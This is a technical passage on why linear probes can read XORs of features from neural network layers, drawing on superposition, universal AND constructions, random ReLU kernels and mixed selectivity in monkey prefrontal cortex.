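In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions for binary features and thresholded readouts. When the active features are chosen at random, recovery is reliable for up to about d/log n of them. When recovery has to work for every possible set, they guarantee it only up to about √d active features, or slightly fewer if the feature vectors are random.

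The claim that networks can store exponentially many features holds in both of the last two rows of the table, since n appears only inside a logarithm. But the difference between the rows matters, because a layer that decodes typical inputs correctly may still fail on unusual combinations of features. Vompa's result also assumes that the feature vectors are evenly distributed and that feature strengths are independent of feature directions. Neither assumption has to hold in a trained network, and Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

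None of these results implies that XOR is linearly decodable. They give the number of features that a linear readout can recover from a given list, and extra dimensions do not add combinations of those features to the list. Even if each of the n features had its own dimension, so that there was no interference, a linear readout could not recover the XOR of two features.

A network could store combinations of features as additional features. It would not have to store the XORs, because XOR = A + B − 2 × AND, so a linear probe that can read A, B and their conjunction can also read their XOR. Conjunctions are also much sparser. If ten features out of a million are active, only 45 pairs have a true conjunction, while about ten million pairs have a true XOR. By Vompa's formula, a layer of about 14,000 dimensions could store all one million features and the conjunctions of all 500 billion pairs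 in a linearly readable form. The number of dimensions is therefore not the main obstacle. The network would also have to compute the conjunctions, which a linear map cannot do.

### Adding up many weak correlations

The 75% ceiling assumes that the other features are independent of A and B. In real data they often aren't, and then their interference can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of text. Under strong compression, or with a penalty on large weights, the network gave related words overlapping directions. "December" then contributed to the readout of "Christmas", which often occurs with it, and made the reconstruction more accurate. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive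 interference. The helpful information comes from the features themselves, so someone with the original word list could also use "December" to guess "Christmas".

Sam Marks, the researcher who ran the Alice experiment, favoured an explanation of this kind for XOR. In the easiest case, the model represents the conjunction of A and B as a feature, and a probe can combine it with A and B to get the XOR. For example, if A is "the first name is Michael" and B is "the last name is Jordan", it is useful for a language model to represent the conjunction, because it identifies a famous person. "Alice" and "not" have no such natural conjunction, but the model may compute many other features that each correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe could add them up.

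A simple calculation shows how well this can work. Suppose that K features are each present with probability 0.55 when the XOR is true and 0.45 when it is false, and are otherwise independent. One such feature gives an accuracy of 55%. A probe that counts how many are present expects 0.55K in one class and 0.45K in the other, so each average lies 0.05K from the midpoint. The random variation in the count has a standard deviation of about 0.5√K. The distance grows faster than the variation, and accuracy rises with K:

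| Number of features K | Distance from midpoint | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.0 | 84% |
| 400 | 20 | 9.9 | 98% |
| 950 | 47.5 | 15.3 | 99.9% |

This does not contradict the proof about XOR. Each of these features averages 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45 in the four conditions. The first and last add up to 0.9 and the middle two to 1.1, so the identity fails and every feature contributes a small interaction term.

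Correlation with A and B is not enough to make their XOR linearly decodable. Suppose other features are each present with probability 0.2 when neither A nor B is present, 0.5 when exactly one is, and 0.8 when both are. These features correlate with A and B much more strongly than the features in the example correlate with the XOR. But 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5, so the identity still holds, and counting more of these features only improves the estimate of A + B.

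The example also makes decoding easier by using features that are present about half the time, whereas superposition requires features to be rare. If each feature is instead present in 1.1% of inputs when the XOR is true and 0.9% when it is false, the ratio of the two probabilities is the same, but each feature is absent from nearly all inputs and so provides little evidence about most of them. A probe then needs about 10,000 features for 84% accuracy and 40,000 for 98%. If the layer has fewer dimensions than that, interference makes the task even harder.

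Second, the features are independent within each class. If every pair in the original example had a correlation of just 0.01, much of the random variation would be shared and would not average out. Accuracy could then never exceed about 84%, however many features the probe counted.

Fewer features are enough if each is more informative. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, about two dozen independent features give 98% accuracy. The probes in the experiment were almost perfect, which requires either many features with the right correlations or a few with very little noise. Marks had doubts about this explanation because both possibilities seemed surprising. It is not obvious why a model should have either for two arbitrary properties, or why these features should correlate strongly with the combination but only weakly with each property alone. Marks still gave this explanation more weight than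 the alternatives.

The experiment's design strengthens this doubt. Each statement about a city and its negation had the same name in front, so "not" was equally common after "Alice" and "Bob", and each name appeared with the same cities whether or not the statement was negated. Apart from chance differences between the two groups of cities, a feature that ignores either the name or "not" cannot correlate with their XOR. Any feature that helps the probe must therefore depend non-additively on both words, so the model must have computed it with a nonlinear step.

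## How a nonlinear layer turns interference into conjunctions

Neurons and attention heads respond nonlinearly, so either can supply the interaction term that a sum of fixed feature vectors lacks. Hoagy Cunningham, the forum commenter who proposed the superposition explanation, had in mind this kind of interference, in which the network computes each of two features slightly differently when the other is present.

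### Components that two features share

Cunningham's example was an attention head that carries both features. Suppose the head splits its attention equally among "Alice", "not" and the rest of the statement, and either word may be missing. Along the direction the head writes for "Alice", its output is proportional to the attention "Alice" gets, so we can take it to be 1/2 with "Alice" alone, 1/3 with both words and 0 without "Alice". The interaction term is 1/3 + 0 − 1/2 − 0 = −1/6.

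This head alone does not make the XOR readable. The midpoint between its outputs for "Alice" alone and "not" alone lies on the line from its output for neither word to its output for both, so no plane can separate the two classes. A small interaction term helps a probe only if it points partly out of the plane spanned by the separate effects of the two features. Adding a second head that attends only to "Alice" and writes in another direction is enough. Subtracting the first head's signal from half of the second head's gives 1/6 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, which is a scaled-down conjunction. Accordingly, in Cunningham's version each feature depends on a sizeable number of heads, only some of which carry both features.

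Cunningham was less sure how the idea would work for neurons, but the arithmetic is simple. A neuron adds its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and a ReLU then replaces a negative total with zero. With weights of 1 on features A and B and a bias of −1, the output is ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. With a bias of 0, the output is 0 for neither feature, 1 for either alone and 2 for both, which is just A + B with no interaction term. Two features that feed the same neuron therefore interact only if some combinations of them make its total negative and others make it positive.

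The sign of the interaction follows from the weights. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on A and B, and let c be the total from everything else. The interaction term is

ReLU(c + w₁ + w₂) + ReLU(c) − ReLU(c + w₁) − ReLU(c + w₂).

The inputs to the two added terms have the same sum as the inputs to the two subtracted terms. If w₁ and w₂ have the same sign, the added terms have the smallest and largest inputs. Because ReLU is convex, their total is then at least as large as that of the subtracted terms, so the interaction is positive or zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the subtracted terms have the smallest and largest inputs, and the interaction is negative or zero. The interaction terms therefore never cancel in a readout that adds the neurons whose weights have the same sign and subtracts the others.

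### Separable and ε-linear conjunctions

A linear probe can often separate AND without any help from neurons, even for every pair of features at once, so an accurate probe for AND is no evidence that any neuron has combined the features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how many dimensions this takes when the feature vectors are random, k features chosen at random from n are active, and each pair has its own probe. When n is vastly larger than k, about 2k ln n dimensions are enough for all the probes to be right with high probability, if their thresholds are well chosen. The figure is 16k ln n with thresholds at the midpoint and the stricter requirement that the expected number of errors be close to zero. The two criteria differ because a rare, unusually large readout causes errors in many conjunctions at once. For a million features with ten active, their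 more detailed formula for the lower figure gives about 1,400 dimensions.

Neurons can also make the conjunction ε-linear, meaning that it is linearly represented in the strong sense: a readout always stays within ε of the correct value, 1 or 0.

The difference matters for what later layers can do. If A and B are ε-linearly represented, one neuron can add the two readouts, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, and its output is within 2ε of AND. Features that are merely separable give no such guarantee. However, the theorem of Hänni and colleagues that their AND can remain inseparable even after another layer is wrong as stated. Their example is a square of activations in which A is present when x₁ > 0 and B when x₂ > 0. Three neurons are enough to separate the conjunction, since

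ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both features are present. The argument behind the theorem does support a weaker conclusion. Points on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and neurons with finite weights give them almost equal outputs, so no layer can return nearly 1 for one and nearly 0 for the other. What is lost is the margin, and a network with interference cannot do without one.

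### Universal AND with shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues show that a layer can compute the conjunction of every pair of features, a task they call universal AND, with far fewer neurons than pairs when few features are active at once. Giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. When a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, this is called computation in superposition.

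Their construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each connection has weight 1 and exists with probability p.

2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is then the number of active features in its subset minus 1, or 0 if the subset contains no active feature.

3. To read the conjunction of A and B, average the outputs of the neurons that are connected to both.

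Suppose that there are 10,000 neurons, p is 0.05 and three features are active. Any two features, A and B, share about 0.05² × 10,000 = 25 neurons. If A and B are both active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, and a few output 2 because they are also connected to the third active feature. If only one of the pair is active, a shared neuron outputs 0 unless it is also connected to one of the other two active features. If neither is active, a shared neuron outputs 0 unless it is connected to at least two of the three active features.

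| State of the pair | Average over the 25 shared neurons | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| One active | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Neither active | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 1/2 separates the first row from the others by a wide margin. The layer has one fiftieth of the neurons that the obvious method needs. The errors all have the same sign because stray connections can only increase the average.

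The proof has to cover every pair and every permitted set of active features. Some of the 499,500 pairs will by chance share only five or six neurons instead of 25, which makes their averages less reliable. Hänni and colleagues therefore set p = log²n/√d, where n is the number of features and d the number of neurons, so that a typical pair shares about log⁴n neurons. With k active features, the stray connections then add an error of at most about k² log²n/√d when at least one of the pair is active, and less when neither is. For fixed k, a layer with on the order of log⁸n/ε² neurons keeps the error of every readout within ε.

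Although log⁸n grows more slowly than any positive power of n, it is large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that it is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. Giving each pair of features its own neuron would take 500 billion neurons. If the proof's unspecified constant is 1, the construction therefore saves neurons only when ε is above about 0.22. The theorem establishes how the number of neurons grows, but provides little information about a layer of a few thousand neurons.

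XOR also requires separate values for A and B, which the construction does not provide. If A is the only active feature, every neuron's total is at most 0, so the layer's output is the same as when nothing is active, and a probe on these neurons alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In a language model, however, each layer's output is added to its input, so a probe on the sum can read A and B from the input and their conjunction from the output.

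So far, each feature has had its own input. If the features arrive in superposition, the neurons must use approximate readouts. Hänni and colleagues read each feature along its own feature vector and feed the results to the same neurons. Each neuron then also receives interference from all np features in its subset, including the inactive ones. For random feature vectors, this noise is typically √(npk/d). With p close to 1/√d, it stays small only if d is well above n^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on k. The paper's abstract gives n^(2/3), but its theorem gives √n, which is smaller. The estimate here supports n^(2/3) for this construction.

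Errors also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by alternating conjunction layers with layers that round each neuron's value to the nearest whole number. They conclude that about n^(2/3)k² neurons per layer can imitate a sparse Boolean circuit of width n on nearly all permitted inputs, though Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch.

### Random layers

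The existence of suitable weights isn't enough to explain the Alice puzzle, because nobody designed LLaMA-2-13B to compute universal AND. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no bias ε-linearly represents the conjunctions of all pairs. They suggest this could explain why probes find arbitrary XORs.

Their readout for A and B gives each neuron a weight of +1 if w₁ and w₂ have the same sign and −1 if they differ, which stops the interaction terms from cancelling. Suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. When only A is active, a neuron's contribution is sign(w₁w₂) × ReLU(w₁). Since w₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of w₁, the contributions average to zero. The same is true when only B is active. When both are active, the average contribution is (√2 − 1)/√π, or about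 0.23. Dividing the readout by this number gives 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise, on average over random weights.

The number of neurons determines how closely a particular layer follows the average. With both features active and no others, a single neuron's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.97, about four times the signal. Averaging over about 1,700 neurons reduces the standard error to a tenth of the signal. Other active features make the task harder by adding noise and by pushing many neurons so far from their thresholds that A and B no longer interact in them.

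| Active features, including A and B | Average signal per neuron | Neurons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5,200 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 72,000 |

For larger k, the signal falls as 1/√k while the noise grows as √k, so the required number of neurons grows as k². A fitted readout can do somewhat better than this simple one.

A and B can also be read separately from the same layer. A readout of sign(w₁) averages 0.40 whenever A is active, whether or not B is, and 0 otherwise. Rescaling these readouts and combining them as A + B − 2 × AND gives the XOR, with roughly twice the noise of AND. A layer of random neurons therefore makes XORs linearly readable without any training. Kernel theory, which describes such layers by the similarities they produce, extends this calculation to other combinations.

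When features are in superposition, their vectors are only nearly orthogonal. A neuron with weight vector w responds to A with strength w·a and to B with strength w·b, where a and b are the feature vectors. If a and b are orthogonal, these two strengths are independent for random w, as the calculation assumes. If they overlap slightly, the strengths are slightly correlated, and the readout acquires a small systematic error. Hänni and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with k times the largest overlap. Because the random layer works directly on the compressed vector, it doesn't need to unpack every feature first, and the number of features can be any fixed power of d. The theorem assumes that all activation vectors have about the same length. Otherwise no single scale factor would work for every input, since the signal depends on how many features are active.

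This mechanism works even when there are no more features than dimensions, because two features in exactly orthogonal directions interact just as well if they feed the same neurons. Superposition increases the number of features that feed the same neurons, which increases the interference.

In a small experiment, the researchers who proved the theorem trained networks with 100 inputs and 100 neurons on universal AND and on the corresponding task for XOR. They then froze the first layer at random values, trained only the readout, and found errors of comparable size in both tasks. Nearly all the errors for AND were below 1/4, the limit for a linear readout of the inputs themselves, which is 1/2 for XOR. They considered the evidence weak because they had no clear standard for how small an error must be to count as success.

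### What training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, asked whether ordinary training would produce the sparse construction. In the main experiments, each of 100 features had its own input, and the network had 1,000 neurons and a trained linear readout for every pair of features. Exactly three features were active at a time. Since most pairs are inactive on any input, Newgas weighted the loss so that the three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two active features, counted equally.

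Training produced a different solution, in which every neuron receives input from every feature. A typical neuron's weights are about 0.1 for roughly three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, with no discernible pattern. Any two features therefore divide the neurons into four classes, according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features active, the outputs of each class are as follows.

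| A | B | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let P, Q, R and S stand for the average outputs of the four classes, from left to right. The conjunction is 4(P + S − Q − R), which gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. This again adds the neurons whose weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. In the table, the neurons with two positive weights stay above their threshold throughout, so all of the nonlinearity comes from the classes with a negative weight.

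The four columns are linearly independent, so a linear readout can produce any of the 16 Boolean functions of A and B. For XOR, Newgas gives (20/3)(Q + R) − (40/3)S, which correctly returns 0, 1, 1 and 0. The printed readout for the first feature, 4P − 4Q + (8/3)R − (8/3)S, returns the second feature instead. Swapping Q and R fixes this. The printed share of neurons with two negative weights, p(1 − p), is also wrong. If p is the fraction of weights that are positive, the share should be (1 − p)². For p = 0.75, the correct four shares are 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%, but with the printed formula they add up to 112.5%.

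The small fourth class matters most for XOR, because the XOR readout gives that class the largest weight. If every neuron is equally noisy, the readout for XOR has about 2.7 times the noise of the one for AND. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to fit the simpler labels when more than one labeling fits the training data.

With k active features, Newgas estimates the variance of the readout error at about k²/d for the dense solution, which agrees with the calculation for random layers, and k/(√d log²n) for the sparse construction. Each neuron in the dense solution is noisier, but every readout averages over all of them. By these estimates, the dense solution has less error when k is below √d/log²n. With 1,000 neurons and 100 features, this limit is only about 1.5, so the comparison cannot by itself explain a result with three active features. The estimates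 omit constant factors, and the training also penalized large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Training still favoured the dense solution with 5,000 neurons, enough for each of the 4,950 pairs to have its own.

The solution began to fail at about ten active features, particularly when there were no more neurons than features. Some networks then computed roughly 0.4(A + B) instead of the conjunction. This is the best least-squares fit by a multiple of A + B when pairs with zero, one and two active features count equally. The random-layer calculation suggests a similar limit. With 1,000 neurons, the standard error rises from 0.23 of the signal for three active features to 0.85 for ten.

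When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, the trained readout followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. So for this task, learning the first layer improves an ability that random weights already provide.

Training can also produce sparse codes, depending on the task and the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network computed the ReLU for only half of the features. With higher powers of the error, which penalize large mistakes more, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature had large positive weights, about 0.34, on five to seven neurons and small negative weights, about −0.02, on the others.

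This network is close to the test Cunningham proposed, because it computes features in superposition and its task does not reward combining them. Suppose a neuron serves A but not B, and both features have a strength of 1. With average weights, it outputs 0.34 for A alone, 0.32 for both, and 0 for B alone, because the ReLU removes the −0.02. The interaction term is therefore −0.02, or 6% of the response to A. Most of it lies in the plane of the separate responses to A and B, where it doesn't help a probe read XOR. But the weights vary from neuron to neuron and some pairs of features share neurons, so a small part will usually lie outside the plane, where a probe could use it if there is little noise.

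### Limits and conditions

Universal AND is a single fixed task, so it does not show that a layer can compute almost any number of chosen conjunctions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that must be able to produce any chosen list of conjunctions, in a given order. Its lower bound comes from counting the possible lists. Ten thousand features have about 50 million pairs, and specifying an ordered list of one million of them takes about 26 million bits. For most such lists, the network's parameters must contain at least that many bits. At eight bits per parameter, this is 3.2 million parameters, or one square weight matrix for about 1,800 neurons.

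In general, computing M chosen conjunctions requires on the order of √(M log M) neurons if the number of layers and the bits per parameter are fixed, so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d conjunctions. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, with about √M log M neurons. For most features, these networks send the two inputs of each required conjunction to the same random set of neurons, which gives each output its own channel.

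The limit does not apply to what a probe can find. The same universal AND layer serves every conjunction, and the readout selects the pair, using a separate set of d weights for each one. A probe may therefore be able to read far more conjunctions from a layer than the network could select and pass on to later layers, so being able to read a conjunction does not show that the network uses it.

The mechanism works best for combinations of few features. To read the conjunction of r features, the sparse construction averages over neurons connected to all r of them, with a bias of −(r − 1). If the connection probability stays at 0.05 and each combination gets 25 neurons, the layer needs 10,000 neurons for pairs, 200,000 for triples and four million for quadruples. In the dense solution, the number of neuron classes doubles with each added feature, and Newgas notes that the error grows quickly.

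Reading out the conjunction of A and B also requires sparsity. With 300 active features, roughly the number active on a token in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the simple readout from a random layer would need about 70 million neurons for a standard error of 0.1. A layer of ordinary size therefore couldn't have a readout for this conjunction that works regardless of which other features are active.

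The problem is easier for a probe trained on a narrow set of inputs. The weights of a layer are fixed after training, so a given set of active features always causes the same error. Features that are active in every statement therefore shift each neuron's total by a constant instead of adding noise that varies between statements. This shift leaves some neurons close to their thresholds, and a fitted probe can give those neurons more weight. Only the features that differ between statements, such as those for the city, have to be averaged out. The statements in the Alice experiment had much in common, so interference could make the XOR readable there even if the same readout would fail on general text.

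## The random-feature and kernel explanations

According to the random-feature account, a nonlinear layer can make XORs linearly decodable without superposition. Any wide nonlinear layer with varied weights spreads its inputs over more dimensions, which makes many dichotomies linearly separable. This happens whether the features are few or many, rare or common, and the layer needs no training.

### A random layer and the cube

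The idea dates back to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, which passed its inputs through a layer of randomly connected units and trained only the readout. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, analysed the general form of this design, a weighted sum of random nonlinear functions. They identified conditions under which it classifies well, and bounded its error on new data in terms of the number of training examples and the number of random functions.

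The eight conditions of the Alice experiment show how much a random layer can add. If the three variables take the values −1 and +1, the conditions are the corners of a cube, and only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies are separable. Now pass the corners through a layer of random ReLU neurons without biases. For any number z,

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2,

so every readout of the layer is the sum of two parts. One is a weighted sum of the three variables. The other has the same value at opposite corners, because |z| does not change when all three variables change sign.

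Neither part correlates with the three-way XOR, which changes sign between opposite corners and is uncorrelated with each single variable. With enough random neurons, the readout can return any eight values that have zero correlation with the three-way XOR. Any other dichotomy agrees with the three-way XOR at some corners and disagrees at others, so values with the right signs can be sized to make the correlation zero. The layer therefore separates 34 of the 35 balanced dichotomies, and without noise its shattering dimensionality is 0.996. With random biases, it can also separate the three-way XOR.

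### Randomly connected neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists arrived at the same idea by studying how animals respond differently to the same stimulus depending on the current rule. If the rule reverses the response, the correct response is an XOR of stimulus and rule. In *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010) modelled a network that holds the current rule as a stable pattern of activity. They found that such a network needs neurons with mixed selectivity for rule and stimulus, and that random connections easily produce them. On average, the network needed only three times as many randomly connected neurons as a network designed for the task. The number grew linearly with the number of events and rules, provided that each neuron responded to a large proportion of the events.

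Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this kind of code in recordings from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in others they looked at the two remembered objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

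Twenty-four conditions have 2²⁴ possible binary classifications, or about 16.8 million. The researchers estimated how many of these a linear classifier could implement, testing it on held-out trials. In the delay after the second object, the number grew with the number of neurons and eventually reached 2²⁴. The researchers had recorded 237 neurons and created more by swapping the identities of the objects in the recorded responses. Simulated neurons that had the same noise but each encoded only one variable supported fewer than 2⁸ classifications.

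Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of the number of binary classifications a linear readout can implement. This estimate matches the dimensionality when the readout can implement every classification, but is less accurate otherwise. For example, by Cover's formula, a readout with eight weights can separate 24 points in general position in about 2¹⁹·⁶ ways, so the estimate would be about 19.6 rather than eight.

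The estimated dimensionality also fell when the monkeys made mistakes. In the recall task, which had 12 conditions, it was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials, based on the 121 neurons with enough error trials. A decoder could still identify both objects as accurately on error trials as on correct ones, so the neurons still encoded the individual variables. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the additive part of every neuron's response, but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part instead.

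This is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because the interaction terms varied with behaviour. It is still a correlation, so some other lapse could have both weakened the interactions and caused the errors. The recordings also do not show where the mixing came from, since either learning or random connections could produce it.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) emphasise that mixed selectivity lets a simple readout produce a huge number of different responses, whereas highly specialised neurons would allow only a few. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, propose a different benefit, protection against noise. They compare codes in which each neuron responds to one particular combination of values of O features, out of K. The squared distance between the two most similar population responses, divided by the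 energy of a response, is 2O/K. With six features, a code for pairs has twice the squared separation of a code for single features at the same energy, and a code for complete combinations has six times as much. But codes that combine more features need more neurons. If each feature has ten values, the three codes need 60, 1,500 and one million neurons respectively.

Johnston and colleagues attribute the benefit to higher dimensionality rather than to sparse activity itself, because rotating the code so that almost every neuron responds to every stimulus leaves the distances unchanged. They also report evidence of mixed selectivity in the brain where it supports no linear decoding that the animal could use. Encoding combinations could therefore benefit a network even if no later layer decodes them.

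### The kernel of a random ReLU layer

A kernel shows which combinations a random layer makes easy to read. Suppose a trained readout's weight vector is a weighted sum of the activation vectors of the training inputs. Its output then depends on a new input only through the inner products between the new activation vector and the training vectors. As the layer grows wider, these inner products, divided by the number of neurons, approach a fixed function of the inputs, which is the kernel. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht started with a kernel and designed random functions whose inner products approximate it, so that a fast linear method could replace a slow kernel method.

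For ReLU neurons without biases and with independent, normally distributed weights, the kernel is easy to derive. Take two inputs of equal length whose similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is r. Let u and v be a neuron's totals for the two inputs, scaled to have variance 1 over the random weights. The average of uv is then r. The averages of u|v| and |u|v are zero, because reversing all of a neuron's weights changes the sign of each product. Writing ReLU(u) as (u + |u|)/2 and ReLU(v) as (v + |v|)/2, the average of their product is

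(r + average of |uv|)/4.

The average of |uv| is (2/π)(√(1 − r²) + r arcsin r), a standard result for normal variables. Doubling the product, so that an input has similarity 1 with itself, and expanding in powers of r gives the normalized kernel:

κ(r) = 1/π + r/2 + r²/(2π) + 0 × r³ + r⁴/(24π) + …

The coefficients of the powers of r, starting with the constant, are 0.318, 0.5, 0.159, 0 and 0.013, and the rest sum to 0.009. The constant is the same for every pair of inputs, so it carries no information about them. The term in r corresponds to single features, and the term in r² corresponds to pairs. The r³ coefficient is zero because |uv| contributes only even powers.

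To see how much weight each combination receives, suppose the input consists of n independent features with values −1 and +1, each in its own direction. For inputs x and y,

r = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ)/n.

The term r/2 gives each single feature a weight of 1/(2n). Squaring r gives

r² = 1/n + (2/n²) Σ (xᵢxⱼ)(yᵢyⱼ), with the sum running over all pairs i < j.

The product xᵢxⱼ is −1 when the two features differ and +1 when they agree, so it is their XOR in this coding. With the coefficient 1/(2π), each pair's XOR has weight 1/(πn²), which is 2/(πn) times the weight of a single feature. The fourth and higher powers raise the XOR weight slightly when n is small.

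| Combination | Weight of each | Relative to a single feature, n = 10 | Relative to a single feature, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 1/(2n) | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of two | 1/(πn²) | 1/16 | 1/157 |
| XOR of three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR of four | 1/(πn⁴) | 1/1,571 | 1/1,570,796 |

In a very wide layer, each combination has its own direction, orthogonal to the others, and its weight is the variance of the normalized activations along that direction. The XOR of two features is therefore readable but much less salient than the features themselves. With ten features, its direction has a sixteenth of the variance of a single feature's direction, or a quarter of the standard deviation.

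Low salience matters because real layers have a limited number of neurons. A simple readout that averages over d neurons has a noise variance of about 1/(dw), where w is the combination's weight. To keep the noise for an XOR at a tenth of the signal, the layer needs about 100πn² neurons, which is 31,000 for ten features and 3.1 million for a hundred. A fitted readout can work with fewer.

A different nonlinearity distributes the weight differently. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 when its total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A threshold of zero makes a neuron respond to half of all inputs, and a higher threshold makes it more selective. For inputs with many independent features, the variance of the activations divides as follows.

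| Neurons | Single features | Pairs | Larger combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| Threshold, active for 50% of inputs | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Threshold, active for 10% | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Threshold, active for 1% | 7% | 19% | 73% |

The second row contains no pairs. A threshold neuron without a bias gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, but the XOR of two features is the same for both, so a linear readout cannot recover the XOR from any number of these neurons. The claim that any nonlinear layer is enough is therefore too strong. The weights and biases must vary enough to produce both opposite and matching responses to opposite inputs.

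The other rows show a trade-off between discrimination (responding differently to similar inputs) and generalization (responding the same way to noisy versions of one input). If noise flips 5% of the features, the similarity r between the original input and the noisy version is about 0.9. The term in r then keeps 90% of its value, the term in r² keeps 81%, and a term in r¹⁰ keeps 35%. Most of the variance of very selective neurons is in the high-order terms, which noise shrinks most. In 2013, Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi found that the sparseness of activity controls this trade-off in randomly connected neurons.

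### Why XORs should fade as they combine more features

The kernel bears on a dispute in the forum discussion of the Alice experiment. Marks worried that if a language model makes the XOR of any two encoded features readable, it should also make the XOR of that result with a third feature readable, and so on. Twenty features have 190 pairs but about a million XORs of all sizes. Rohin Shah replied that accidental XORs should get weaker as the number of basic features in them grows. This would limit how many a probe can find and explain why basic features are more salient than XORs.

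Marks objected that even the two-way XORs were useless to the model. If the model computes those but not the XORs of XORs, it would seem to need some record of which directions are basic. A random layer doesn't need such a record, because every combination passes through the same neurons and the powers of 1/n in the kernel make the larger combinations weaker.

The three-way XOR breaks the pattern of smooth fading only under special conditions. Features present in every input act like a bias and restore it. If they make up half of the input's squared length, a pair's XOR has about 0.28/n of a single feature's weight, and a three-way XOR has about 0.33/n of a pair's. If they make up 90%, the figure for pairs falls to about 0.09/n. A second random layer also restores the three-way XOR, because the constant in the first layer's kernel acts as a bias for the second. After two layers, a pair has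 about 0.9/n of a single feature's weight, and a three-way XOR has about 0.6/n of a pair's. Depth gives combinations more relative weight, but each further variable still reduces that weight by a factor of about n.

Shah's proposal therefore holds for random layers when many features vary independently. When only three or four vary, the fading is mild. With three features and no constant part, the XOR of two features has about a quarter of the weight of a single feature.

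### Roger's simulation

Fabien Roger tested whether random networks produce XORs by accident. Treating each entry as a feature, Roger passed vectors of −1s and +1s through ten random ReLU blocks with skip connections. A linear probe on the output could read XORs of the features when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when every entry was independent. Roger noted that features in language models are often redundant in this way, though perhaps not enough to produce the effect.

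The kernel explains part of this result, because copying reduces the number of independent features n without changing the width. Another limit holds for any network, random or trained. If features are independent and take both values equally often, their XORs are uncorrelated with one another and with the single features. Apart from a constant, the linear readouts of a layer with d dimensions form a space of at most d dimensions. So for any set of mutually uncorrelated labels, the squared correlations between each label and its best readout add up to at most d.

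In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 independent features that are all perfectly readable use up the entire total, so every readout has zero correlation with every XOR and no probe can beat the 75% baseline. If the input instead contains ten copies of 100 features, the single features use up 100 of the total. That leaves 900 for 4,950 pairs, so the average squared correlation for an XOR is at most 0.18. With 50 copies of 20 features, there are only 190 pairs, and the limit allows all of them to be readable. The skip connections in Roger's networks help keep the single features readable, so almost none of the total was left for XORs in the non-redundant case.

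*Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* models neurons whose branches, the dendrites, respond nonlinearly to their own inputs. With random connections and strong nonlinearities, such neurons can have mixed selectivity for three to four inputs. This mechanism relies on the inputs being represented redundantly.

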